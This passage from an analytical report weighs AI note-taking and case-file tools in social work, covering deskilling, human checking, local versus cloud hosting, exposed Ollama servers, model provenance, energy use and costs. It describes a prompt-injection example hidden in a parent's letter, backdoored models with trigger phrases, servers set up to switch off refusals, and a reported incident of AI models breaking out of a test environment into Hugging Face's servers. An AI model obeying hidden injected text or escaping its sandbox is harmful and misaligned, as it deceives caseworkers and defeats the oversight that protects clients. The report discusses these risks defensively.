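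In the three months before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

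The software may not have caused the whole decline. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those done with the software, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the original rate. This suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

The study can serve only as a warning for casework. A doctor who expects the software to mark a growth may search less hard, and a caseworker who expects the draft to list the risks may analyse a case less carefully. But finding a growth is a visual task, and a laboratory can confirm the finding within days. A caseworker may not learn for months, if ever, whether she judged a family correctly. A decline in her skills would therefore be harder to detect, and might affect her analysis more than her listening.

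New staff are probably at greater risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025) gave some students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice. These students did 48% better than students without a chatbot during practice, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. School mathematics differs greatly from social work, but the result suggests that a trainee would learn more from a tool that prompts her to check her note for omissions than from one that writes the note.

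Staff also learn by asking colleagues. The Department of Health and Social Care praises Hey Geraldine, an assistant that Peterborough's council based on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or some 300 hours in total. But an experienced colleague might respond to a trainee's question by asking what she noticed in the client's kitchen, which may teach her more than a direct answer would.

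An agency could measure the effect on its own staff. Before introducing a tool, it could show staff a recorded practice interview and have them write the note and the analysis unaided. It could repeat the exercise with a different interview after six months and a year. The markers shouldn't know who uses the tool. If regular users began to miss things that their colleagues still noticed, managers would know before a client was harmed.

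### Comparing the safeguards

The easiest way for professionals to protect their judgement is to form a view before seeing the draft. After a visit, the caseworker could take three minutes to write down what happened, what worries her and what she will do next. She will then notice if the draft leaves out her main worry, which a sentence-by-sentence check would not reveal. Writing the notes also keeps her practising analysis. Inspectors of British social care services follow a stricter version, in which the model helps write the report only after the inspection and the decision, according to *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, a government record of their drafting tool. Both versions depend on the professional doing the thinking first, and first impressions can be wrong.

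Keeping the recording also helps when somebody later disputes the note. Lefley points out that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a council asks a court to remove a child partly because the mother mentioned suicide, and she denies saying it, the judge cannot check once the audio is gone. People may also dispute accurate notes because they know that no recording exists. Handwritten notes have always had this weakness, but the person who wrote them could at least tell a court what she remembered, whereas nobody can remember hearing a sentence that the tool invented.

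Recording has drawbacks for clients, though. Some children associate being recorded with police interviews, and some social workers would not record a person with paranoia. A council that keeps every recording also builds a large archive of people's worst moments. JUSTICE therefore wants judges, social workers and families to help decide what councils should keep. Keeping audio for cases that may reach court, until those cases end, seems a sensible starting point.

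Neither measure works if staff have no time for it. Parker argues that councils should reserve part of the saved time for checking and include checking in any estimate of costs and benefits. A manager could schedule the check as part of the visit and keep caseloads unchanged until she knows how long careful checking takes. Protected time is the most important of the five safeguards because the others all need somebody's attention. It is also the first one that a council short of money will want to drop. Morgan told his staff from the start that the tool was not meant to save money, and he has not used it to give them more cases.

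He also made use of the tool optional, though he required 1,100 staff to train on it, and about 300 now use it regularly. A professional can therefore put the tool away when it would upset a client or when she needs to write in order to think, but she may also have to settle difficult ethical questions alone. Some councils ban the tools from statutory assessments and safeguarding work, while others allow them if the client consents and the social worker reviews the output. A professional needs clear limits as well as a right to refuse. That right also means little if managers set caseloads by what users of the tool can handle. If managers set a target of two home visits a day on the assumption that a model writes the notes, a social worker who writes her own cannot meet it.

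Clients can catch errors that nobody else would. The person whose draft mentioned suicidal thoughts would have objected immediately. Letting clients read the note within a few days gives the social worker a chance to correct it while both still remember the conversation. Client review won't reveal errors that favour the client, as in the opening case. Staff must also remove anything that could put another person at risk, and a young child can't review a file.

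Clients care about the check as well. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England. Each read about a care assessment with ordinary notes, with AI notes that a social worker checked, or with AI notes and no mention of a check. Carers rated the last version much lower on almost every measure of fairness. Compared with ordinary notes, they thought the checked version gave more information for a fair decision but was worse for privacy and for being treated as a person. The description told them that a social worker had checked the summary, but not how long she had spent on it.

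The Ada Lovelace Institute wants councils to make AI-written records easy to identify. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers review notes partly to make sure they don't look AI-written. Their aim is good, since they want each record to be personal to the child. But if they remove the signs of AI authorship without adding a label, a judge or former client who reads a doubtful sentence years later has no reason to ask whether anybody said it.

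## What does local hosting protect, and what stays exposed?

When the caseworker in the opening case asks how the father has got on, the software gives the model her question and several notes about his temper, his children and his work. If the model runs on her agency's own server, that text stays on the agency's network, whereas a cloud service sends it to a company's data centre, where the agency depends on its contract and the company's security to protect it.

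### One question on three systems

If her agency buys a business subscription to ChatGPT, her browser encrypts the text before sending it, so nobody can read it on the way. The data centre must then decrypt it, because the model can only work on readable text. OpenAI could therefore read it, and its rules determine which staff may do so. According to a guide by Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, authorised employees may open conversations on the Enterprise plan only to resolve an incident, to recover a conversation with the user's permission, or where the law requires it. If an agency's own software sends the text through OpenAI's programming interface (API), authorised employees may also read it to provide engineering support or investigate abuse.

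By default, OpenAI keeps business chats until the user deletes them, and an Enterprise customer can set a limit of 90 days or more. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. OpenAI keeps text sent through its API for up to 30 days, and some customers qualify for no retention.

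A provider can store text in one place and run the model in another. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, eligible customers can choose among ten countries and regions for storage, including Canada and the UK, but only the United States or Europe for running the model. A Canadian agency could therefore store its chats in Canada and still have them processed abroad.

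Government contracts usually follow the same route on stricter terms. The New Jersey Office of Innovation describes an assistant for state employees that runs on state infrastructure under state-negotiated terms and does not use state data to train an outside company's model.

| Stage | Commercial cloud service | Government cloud contract | Agency's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the text | Encrypted for the moments it takes to reach the provider; the laws of the countries at both ends apply | The same, often within one country | Crosses only the agency's network, under domestic law |
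| Running the model | Readable on the provider's machines for seconds; the provider's home law applies wherever they are | The same, with the contract limiting location and staff access | Readable to the agency's IT administrators for seconds, under domestic law |
| Keeping a copy | The user, her administrators and some provider staff can read it; up to 30 days through OpenAI's API, or until deleted in ChatGPT; same laws as above | The user, authorised officials and any provider staff the contract allows; the contract and public-records rules set the period; same laws as above | The user, permitted colleagues and IT administrators; the agency sets the period within domestic law |

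For agencies outside the United States, the most disputed issue is the law of the provider's home country. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities with the right court order make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft France's chief lawyer to guarantee that public-sector data would never go to the US government without French consent. He replied that he couldn't guarantee this under oath, but that no such transfer had ever happened, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

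Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that a request for the content of files requires a judge and probable cause to expect evidence of a specific serious crime (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She added that Microsoft contests vague or excessive requests, and that the European Union adopted its own rule in 2023 for ordering cloud companies to hand over evidence wherever it is stored. The risk to an ordinary benefits file therefore seems small, but a French agency cannot remove it by choosing a data centre in Paris.

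### What local hosting removes

With a local model, no AI provider receives the text, so none can read it, leak it, hand it to a court or train on it. OpenAI already promises not to train on business data by default, so on training the agency mainly gains certainty. That certainty can matter a lot to some professions. Alkiek and colleagues cite American Bar Association guidance that lawyers may not put a client's confidences into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs unless the client gives informed consent.

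Local hosting also makes an agency less dependent on a supplier. France's national health data platform, founded in 2019, became dependent on Microsoft, which was meant to host it for two years. Six years after the launch, a Senate inquiry found that the state had never carried out its plan for leaving, and that moving would cost far more than a French host would have cost at the start. The Senate's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route* calls the choice of Microsoft a clear error, "si ce n'est une faute politique" (if not a political failing). An agency can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes its prices or terms, though it will probably still need foreign chips.

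Finally, a local system keeps working when the internet connection fails. Staff in the office can still use a model on a server in the agency's data centre, but a caseworker in a house with no mobile signal needs a model on the device she is carrying.

### What stays exposed on the agency's own server

Local hosting does not stop a staff member from looking up her former partner's file. Her login is valid, and her question looks like any other. The model makes the misuse quicker because she can ask one question instead of reading 73 notes. An agency can restrict staff to their current cases and have someone review the search logs. Maheswarapu, the Florida official who wrote for GovTech, proposes using a small local model for that review. It would look for combinations of events that seem innocent separately, such as a login at an odd hour, followed by the opening of a client record the employee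 has never viewed before, and then an unusual payment.

Honest staff can also see records they shouldn't. Shared drives often contain forgotten folders that everyone has permission to open, and a search by meaning will find them. A staff member who asks about adoption support might get an adoptive family's address, which the birth relatives must not learn. The software enforces permissions as they are set, so the agency needs to correct any wrong ones before it indexes the files.

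The system's logs, backups and search index all contain client details. The index represents each passage as a list of numbers, which can be partly turned back into text. If the agency deletes only the original file on its deletion date, much of the content remains in these copies. Laptops can also be stolen. Disk encryption protects a laptop that is switched off, but offers much less protection if the laptop is unlocked when stolen. Loading only the day's cases onto the laptop limits how many client files a theft exposes.

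Servers also need security updates. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program many people use to run local models. A stranger who could reach the server could read parts of its memory, including other users' conversations, with three requests and no password. A corrected version came out on 25 February 2026, and the security company Cyera published the flaw on 5 May. An agency that updated its software every month had the fix by then, but a server set up in January and never updated was still vulnerable.

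The remaining risk comes from the documents. A model receives its instructions and the documents as one continuous text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. Suppose a parent in a custody dispute emails the agency a letter that includes an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system to report that he has completed all his courses. The caseworker can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the letter and may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it works equally well on a local model because the letter arrives through the agency's normal correspondence.

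The harm from hidden text in a letter depends on what the system can do. If the model only writes text, the result is a false sentence, and a caseworker who looks for support in the visible part of the letter will find none. If the model can also send emails or change records, the hidden text may trigger an action before anyone checks. An agency can strip hidden text from incoming files and require a person to approve every action.

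### Servers left open to the internet

A local server is private only if outsiders can't reach it. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, changing one setting opens it to the public internet, and Ollama does not ask for a password. Someone might change that setting so colleagues can use the model from home.

SentinelLABS, a security research group, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to count the servers opened in this way. They scanned repeatedly over 293 days in 2025 and found 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. The security newsletter insecurestack (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, 2026) searched Shodan, an existing index of internet-connected devices, and compared its result with an earlier one by Cisco Talos.

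| Count by | Date | Method | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, cited by insecurestack | September 2025 | One search of Shodan | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | Repeated scans, counting each server once | 175,108, of which about 23,000 were persistent |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | One search of Shodan | About 25,000 |
| Cyera, cited by NewMaxx | May 2026 | Estimate | About 300,000 |

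These counts measure different things. The SentinelLABS total includes every server that was open at any time during the scans, and 36% of them, or about 63,000, appeared only once. Its persistent group is more comparable to a single search, and is close to the 25,000 that insecurestack found. The Shodan results rose 22-fold in seven months, but much of that rise probably reflects better detection, since SentinelLABS was already finding thousands of persistent servers in 2025. Searches can also miss servers that don't use Ollama's standard port, the numbered channel on which a program receives requests. In Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an undated count of 10,600 servers, more than a quarter used a different port.

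None of the counts measures how many of the servers belong to public services. More than half of the servers SentinelLABS found were on networks that include home internet connections, so many are probably hobbyists' machines. But some had the pair of models that a document search needs. If such a server could search a charity's case files, a stranger could probably get a summary of any client's file by asking for one. About 48% of the servers advertised the ability to use other software, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk when outsiders can give the instructions.

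An agency can check in a few minutes whether its server is exposed by trying to reach it from outside the network. Staff who need the server at home should have to sign in to the agency's network first.

### Where the model came from

A downloaded model is a large file of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do. Anyone can alter an open-weight model and publish the result under a similar name. Some older file formats can also carry program code that runs when the file is opened, so agencies should use formats that hold only numbers.

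Even a reputable source of models can be hacked. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that in July 2026 two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An intruder who replaced a popular file there could reach thousands of local servers at once. To help agencies detect such changes, developers can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, which an agency can recalculate after downloading. Matching codes show that nobody has changed the file since the developer calculated the checksum, but not what the developer put in it. A developer could train a model to behave normally except when a particular phrase appears, and ordinary accuracy tests would be unlikely to include that phrase.

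Local models also lack the safeguards of a hosted service. A provider can watch for abuse, block some requests and close accounts, whereas the maker of a downloaded model never learns how people use it. SentinelLABS found at least 201 open servers with standard instructions that switch off a model's refusals. Child welfare staff may legitimately want fewer refusals, because a cautious model might decline to summarise a description of abuse. The agency then has to set its own limits on who can ask for what.

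Some of the most popular open-weight models come from China, so an agency might worry that client data could end up there. Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the second most common model family on the servers that SentinelLABS found.

The Michigan child welfare lab runs newer Qwen models on its office computer, which is disconnected from the internet. Running a model offline is the best answer to the fear of spying, because it sends no data out. The model is a file of numbers, and only the software that runs it can open a connection. The agency can block that software's internet access.

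Running a model on a disconnected machine protects against spying but not against tampering. A model with a hidden flaw could still give wrong answers, and it could do more harm on a system that lets it send messages or run code. American and European models could have the same flaw. For a task like finding mentions of opioids, where staff can compare the labels with the notes, a disconnected Chinese model seems a small risk. An agency should be much more careful about letting any downloaded model act without approval. It should also keep the labelled files from its accuracy tests so that it can quickly test a replacement if it has to stop using a model.

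### The Massachusetts assistant

Massachusetts has chosen a cloud service and relies on its contract to protect residents' data. On 13 February 2026, the state announced that it would give ChatGPT to its executive branch (*Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026). About 40,000 employees are due to get it, including people who handle benefits, health coverage and child protection.

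The state's page for staff, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant*, promises a "walled-off environment" and a thorough review of the vendor's controls. Technology secretary Jason Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that the contract requires OpenAI to keep the data in Massachusetts and prohibits training on it. He also said that other users, including managers, can't see an employee's prompts, and that a separate workspace for regulated health data was in development. The *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* say that the state logs basic activity but reviews the logs only through legal or administrative processes.

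Some of these promises are hard to take literally. OpenAI's published storage options are by country, not by state, so keeping data "in Massachusetts" would need a special arrangement. The state also tells staff that it doesn't share prompts outside state government, yet OpenAI's machines have to process every prompt. Hiding prompts from managers protects staff from surveillance, but it makes it harder to notice an employee asking about people she has no reason to look up.

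Critics mostly objected that they couldn't check the promises. State representative Erika Uyterhoeven wrote in *Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you* (2026) that the state had not released the contract or the data processing agreement. She did not predict that residents' data would reach immigration enforcement, but pointed out that the federal immigration agency ICE also uses OpenAI's technology. The Action Network petition *Tell Gov. Healey* also objected that the contract had not been released.

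By April, The Shoestring had reported in *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026) that the contract does forbid training on state data. But the state had withheld all details of 31 of its 40 listed AI uses, along with technical logs that could have confirmed its claims. The privacy assessment field was blank in each of the other nine records. In October, after a series of AI hacking incidents, Smith reported in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (2026) that officials still considered the data safe and advocates still had concerns.

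Local hosting would settle part of this dispute, since nobody would need to trust OpenAI about training or staff access. It would not supply the missing privacy assessments or stop another part of government from demanding the data. Massachusetts is piloting a separate tool, built with the consultancy Accenture, that summarises phone calls about SNAP benefits. The caseworker can edit the summary before it enters the benefits record, and the state doesn't keep the full transcript. The federal government has demanded detailed personal data on every SNAP recipient, and a judge has twice blocked the demand. The executive order behind it covers "data generated by" state programmes that receive federal money, and it is unclear whether that includes AI summaries. If it does, the order would also apply to summaries stored on the state's own server.

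The OpenAI contract is also stricter than some of the state's other plans. Under a draft contract for the state's Medicaid programme, vendors would be expected to refine their AI models on client data. They would have to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, but could still own models trained on it.

### Why removing names is not enough

An agency might hope to use any service safely by taking the names out first. But a case file describes a person in such detail that the name is often unnecessary. Imagine a county with 50,000 families. One family in ten has three children, one in 20 has a father who works nights, one in 50 arrived from abroad in the past two years and one in 100 has a child with epilepsy. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of families that match all four is

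50,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.05

A file that mentions all four details therefore almost certainly describes one family, and a neighbour or teacher could identify them. Such details are often related, so the true number of matching families may be higher, but most files contain far more than four details. Removing all of them would make the file anonymous but also useless, because the night shifts, for example, may explain why the father missed his course.

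Removing names can also make a file misleading. "[NAME] told [NAME] that [NAME] had hit him" could describe a violent father, a violent brother or a false accusation. In the Canadian study, such placeholders led the model to attribute one person's actions to another. Consistent labels such as "Parent A" and "Child 2" preserve the roles, but they let a reader connect everything the file contains about each person. The agency also has to guard the list that links labels to names.

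A more ambitious approach is to use synthetic data, which software generates to match the statistical patterns in real records. Massachusetts has sought bids for a platform that would do this with residents' data and let companies train models on the results. If the software copies an unusual family's record too closely, that family may be recognisable. The Shoestring found that the state had not defined how to test for this, and had told bidders that the balance between privacy and usefulness should be "configurable". The project is now under further review.

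### When the cloud is safer

Local hosting can keep clients' data from AI providers but still leave it exposed to others. For example, a charity with twelve staff might rely on a volunteer who looks after its computers on Fridays. The volunteer installs a model on an old server and opens it to the internet so that advisers can work from home. The server requires no sign-in, nobody updates its software, and its logs contain clients' debts and diagnoses. Anyone who finds the server might be able to read those logs.

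A business cloud service would protect those clients better. OpenAI has security staff on call at all hours, pays outsiders to test its defences, and lets customers require a second proof of identity at sign-in. With short data retention and a signed data agreement, the charity would be trusting one company with a commercial reason to keep its promises. That company can fail too, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models showed, and a large provider is an attractive target because it holds so many customers' files. Still, a targeted attack on a well-guarded provider is less likely than a stranger finding a server with no password.

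An agency can get better privacy from its own server than from a contract with an outside provider if it has the staff to maintain that server. They have to install security updates within days, remove access when people change jobs, read the access logs and test the backups, and someone has to cover when they are on holiday. A disconnected computer in a locked office is safer still for work that one analyst can do alone. An agency without those staff would do better to share a server run by a larger public body, or to use a cloud service that its legal duties allow.

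## What does it cost in energy, equipment and staff time?

Perron and colleagues argue that a small local model saves energy and staff time. Their lab uses Llama 8B on one local machine to classify batches of 50,000 case notes in 48 hours, or about 3.5 seconds a note. They estimate that people would need about 2,000 hours to read the same notes, and conclude that manual review uses "orders of magnitude more energy". The time saving is plausible for this kind of batch work, but the energy claim is much too strong.

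They give no power measurements, so testing the claim requires assumptions. A workstation with a busy graphics card might draw 400 watts, or about 19 kilowatt-hours (kWh) over 48 hours. A reader's office computer might draw 50 watts, or 100 kWh over 2,000 hours. Under these assumptions, manual review uses about five times as much electricity as the workstation. Each reader's computer would have to draw almost a kilowatt for the difference to reach "orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold.

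Perron and colleagues also rounded up the reading time. At their rate of two minutes a note, 50,000 notes take 1,667 hours. The table uses 1,667 hours and varies the other assumptions.

| Equipment | Human checking | Model and checking | Manual review | Manual review uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 W workstation, 50 W office computer | None | 19 kWh | 83 kWh | 4.3 times as much |
| 200 W workstation, 100 W office computer | None | 10 kWh | 167 kWh | 17 times as much |
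| 800 W server, 20 W laptop | None | 38 kWh | 33 kWh | 0.9 times as much |
| 400 W workstation, 50 W office computer | 30 seconds a note | 40 kWh | 83 kWh | 2.1 times as much |
| 400 W workstation, 50 W office computer | Every note reread | 103 kWh | 83 kWh | 0.8 times as much |

Even these ratios probably overstate the saving. When a model takes over their reading, staff still use their computers for other work, so the agency's electricity use would rise by 19 kWh, which costs about €6 at €0.30 per kWh. Few agencies would pay people to read 50,000 old notes, so the model is often doing work that staff would not have done.

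Staff time is the stronger argument. At an assumed €30 an hour, reading every note would cost €50,000. Checking a random sample of 1,000 notes, which is enough for research and planning, would take 33 hours and cost €1,000.

### The comparison with a frontier model

Perron and colleagues also compare Llama with GPT-4o, which they say is 220 times the size. That figure is an estimate, because the same paper describes the exact parameter counts of such models as trade secrets.

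Even a correct total parameter count would be a poor guide to energy use, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, cite an estimate that GPT-4o uses about 100 billion for each token, which is about 12 times as many as Llama, not 220 times. The energy per answer also depends on the hardware and on how many people share it.

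### Small models on the same machine

A smaller model normally uses less energy than a larger one on the same machine, because the processor reads fewer parameters and does fewer calculations for each token. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues measured this in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), using a consumer graphics card of the kind a charity might buy. They gave each model 15 prompts, from one-line factual questions to requests for long explanations, and recorded the card's power draw. The table shows average watt-hours (Wh) per prompt.

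| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.03 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.10 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.23 | – |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Reasoning can cancel the energy savings of a small model. The 0.8-billion-parameter model used nearly three times as much energy with reasoning as the 7-billion-parameter model did without it, because the smaller model wrote far more text. Reasoning greatly improved the smallest models' accuracy on the Michigan child welfare records, so an agency may decide that the improvement justifies the extra electricity. It should then compare the small model with a larger one that answers directly.

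Storing parameters with fewer bits also saves energy. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Intelligence per Watt* that going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use to about a third. On one set of graduate-level questions, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 49%.

### Why a data centre can use less per answer

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the energy use of the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them for 0.06, idle machines kept in reserve for 0.02, and cooling and other overheads for 0.02.

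Google's median figure is about the same as the energy the consumer card used for a 7-billion-parameter model, although Zähl and colleagues did not count the rest of the computer or the idle time between prompts. Google's model was probably larger. The comparison is rough because Google does not disclose the length of the prompts, and a median does not show how much energy the most demanding ones use.

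Questions about case files also need more energy than a typical chat, because the model has to read the retrieved notes. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compared 134 published estimates of energy use per query, mostly for large models in data centres. The typical figure was 0.34 Wh for a short answer, 2.9 Wh for a question about a long document and 4.7 Wh for an answer with reasoning. One modelling study supplied 91 of the 134 estimates, including most of those for answers with reasoning. A fair test would run the same case-file questions on both systems.

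Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran identical models on an Apple M4 Max, a high-end desktop chip, and on data-centre chips. They used general chat and reasoning questions, and software scored the answers. When the chips handled one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the Apple chip, and a specialised chip from SambaNova gave 6.5 to 7.4 times as many. Data-centre chips finish sooner because they have faster memory and circuits designed for this work. A five-year-old graphics card at an agency would probably be less energy-efficient than the Apple chip.

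Data centres gain even more from batching, or processing many requests together. When the B200 handled 64 requests at once, its power draw rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per question for an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 1.79 Wh to 0.15 Wh. At that load, the B200 gave about 28 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the Apple chip answering one person. A charity with five advisers will rarely have even five questions to process at once.

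Cooling matters less. Google's data centres use about 9% more electricity than their computers alone, and the industry average is 56% more. A small server room with its own air conditioner could exceed both figures, while a desktop computer in an ordinary office may need no extra cooling.

### The cost of waiting

A small office's machine is idle for most of the day. *SmartIntent* (2026), a test of local models for controlling buildings, measured two computers with graphics cards at 51 and 54 watts when idle. Small Apple M4 and Nvidia Jetson machines drew 5 to 7 watts.

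Suppose a charity asks 100 questions a day. A 52-watt machine that is on for ten hours uses about 5 Wh of idle electricity per answer, many times what it uses to write the answer. Leaving it on all night raises this to about 13 Wh. For a 6-watt machine, the figure is 1.4 Wh even if it is never switched off. A model on a laptop that the caseworker already has open adds hardly any idle energy.

Data-centre hardware has the same problem if only one agency uses it. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) ran models of under 10 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre card. The models turned written requests into computer-network settings, a task with long inputs and short answers, like copying details from a form. Each request used 0.044 to 0.148 Wh without reasoning.

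At 10,000 requests a day, however, idling accounted for 81% to 97% of the card's electricity, which raised the total to 0.25–0.32 Wh per request. If the same card handled only 100 requests a day, each request would use about 25 Wh. A council that buys a powerful server to be safe could therefore use far more energy than one that buys a modest desktop.

Some of the idle power is easy to avoid. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) found that keeping a model service ready adds 26 to 67 watts per data-centre card, because the software holds the chip at full speed even when it is idle. One driver setting removes nearly all of this extra power use, which would save roughly 230 to 590 kWh per card over a year.

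A local machine can also use less energy than a dedicated server. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that a Mac Studio in use 30% of the time needs 19 Wh per question, against 37 Wh for a server with two H100s. Those figures are miscalculated. The paper's own formula gives 16 Wh for the server, and the same method gives 8 Wh for the Mac, so the Mac still uses about half as much energy. But the estimate assumes that the server answers one question at a time, and a commercial cloud service would use the spare capacity to answer other customers' questions.

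Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system in which software sent easier questions to small models on Apple computers and the rest to a 235-billion-parameter model in a data centre. If the software chose the right model 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy than sending every question to the large model would have. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, not from running them locally. An agency that cares mainly about energy should therefore run a small model on a busy shared server, if client confidentiality allows it.

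### Making the hardware

Manufacturing the equipment also causes emissions, but Bahi found no per-task energy estimate that included them. *EcoServe* (2025) cites research attributing over half of the lifetime emissions of typical data-centre hardware to manufacturing, transport and disposal. The share depends heavily on the electricity supply. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) attributes about 46% of the emissions from training a French model to making the hardware. The share is this large because French electricity produces only about 22 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh.

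Published figures for single components are much lower than a whole machine's footprint. *GreenLLM* (2024) estimates, from a model, that making one data-centre graphics processor emits 10 to 26 kg of carbon dioxide, excluding the rest of the computer. If making a complete workstation emits 300 kg and the charity uses it for 100 answers a day, 250 days a year, for five years, manufacturing adds 2.4 grams to each of the 125,000 answers.

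If the machine runs for ten hours a day, each answer uses about 5.6 Wh, including idle time. That would add 2.6 grams of emissions per answer at the world average of 458 grams per kWh, but only 0.12 grams in France. A French charity would therefore cut its emissions more by keeping the machine for longer than by making it more efficient.

Google's manufacturing emissions are about 0.01 grams per median prompt, because so many people share each chip. Its published total of 0.03 grams includes a reduction for the clean energy it buys. If the total were calculated from the average emissions of the grids Google uses, it would be about 0.09 grams, still far below the charity's figure.

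Using a computer the charity already owns avoids almost all new manufacturing. A second-hand graphics card has a similar advantage, and *DumpsterCluster* (2026) counts no new manufacturing emissions for reused cards. But on a high-carbon grid, the emissions from an old card's extra electricity use could eventually exceed the manufacturing emissions avoided.

### What one checked output costs

The full cost of an output includes the staff time around it. If *F* is the yearly cost of equipment, electricity and technical support, *N* is the number of outputs a year, *w* is the professional's cost per minute, and *t* is the average number of minutes spent checking, correcting and later repairing each output, then

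cost per checked output = *F*/*N* + *w* × *t*

The example below uses the same charity, with 25,000 outputs a year. As in the earlier illustration, the model is wrong 20% of the time, the adviser fixes 60% of those errors, and 9.6% of outputs are wrong after the adviser's check. The example also assumes that a quarter of the remaining errors are eventually discovered. All the prices and times are assumptions.

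| Item | Assumption | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | €5,000 workstation, used for five years | €0.04 |
| Electricity | 140 kWh a year at €0.30 | €0.002 |
| Technical support | 100 hours a year at €50 | €0.20 |
| Checking | Two minutes at €30 an hour | €1.00 |
| Correcting errors found in the check | 12% of outputs, three minutes each | €0.18 |
| Repairing errors found later | 2.4% of outputs, one hour each | €0.72 |
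| **Total** | | **€2.14** |

Computing costs €0.24 per output, including equipment, electricity and technical support. The adviser's time costs €0.50 a minute, so checking an output costs more than the computing if it takes longer than about 29 seconds. If the check takes an hour, as it did for some social workers with AI-drafted visit notes, it costs €30 and computing makes up less than 1% of the total.

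For a very small user, computing can cost more than checking. The workstation still needs updates, backups and tests even if it produces only 2,000 outputs a year, so computing costs rise to about €3 per output. Checking each output would have to take more than six minutes to cost as much. Most of the €3 pays for technical support, the item that a charity with a helpful volunteer is most likely to leave out of its budget.

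A more accurate model can save far more money than cheaper equipment. If the error rate fell from 20% to 10% and the adviser still caught 60% of the errors, corrections and repairs would cost about €9,400 less a year, nearly twice the price of the workstation. Eliminating the electricity bill would save €42.

The total of €2.14 equals a little over four minutes of the adviser's time. If she can do the task unaided in three minutes, the tool loses money unless it also prevents mistakes. It might, since the Los Angeles caseworkers gave many more correct answers with a chatbot's suggestions, though they saved almost no time. An agency should therefore estimate the cost of errors in unaided work too. These figures exclude the cost of errors to clients, who may lose a month's benefit over a mistake that takes staff an hour to fix.

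Local hosting is also hard to justify on computing costs alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list August 2025 commercial prices of $0.035 per million tokens read and $0.138 per million written for an 8-billion-parameter model. If each question needed 3,000 tokens of notes and produced a 300-token answer, the charity's 25,000 questions would cost less than $4 a year. A 235-billion-parameter model would cost about $23. A cloud service also brings contract and legal costs, and staff have to check its answers just as carefully. Even so, privacy is the main argument for the workstation.

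### What French public bodies have spent

Cunéo and colleagues, the French government inspectors, looked at costs across the public sector in April 2026. They found that AI projects need much more than a licence, because agencies also pay to prepare data, repair old IT systems, meet legal and security requirements, maintain the software and train staff. Many of these costs recur every year, but agencies often fund projects from short-term innovation budgets, a practice the inspectors call unsustainable.

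The inspectors warn that actual costs usually exceed forecasts. This is plausible, but they cite only an article in the trade magazine *CIO* and do not compare forecasts with final bills for named French projects. Their criticism of the government's 2007 method for valuing digital projects is better supported. The method leaves out repeated testing and the cost of helping staff adopt a tool, and counts only staff savings and shorter delays as benefits.

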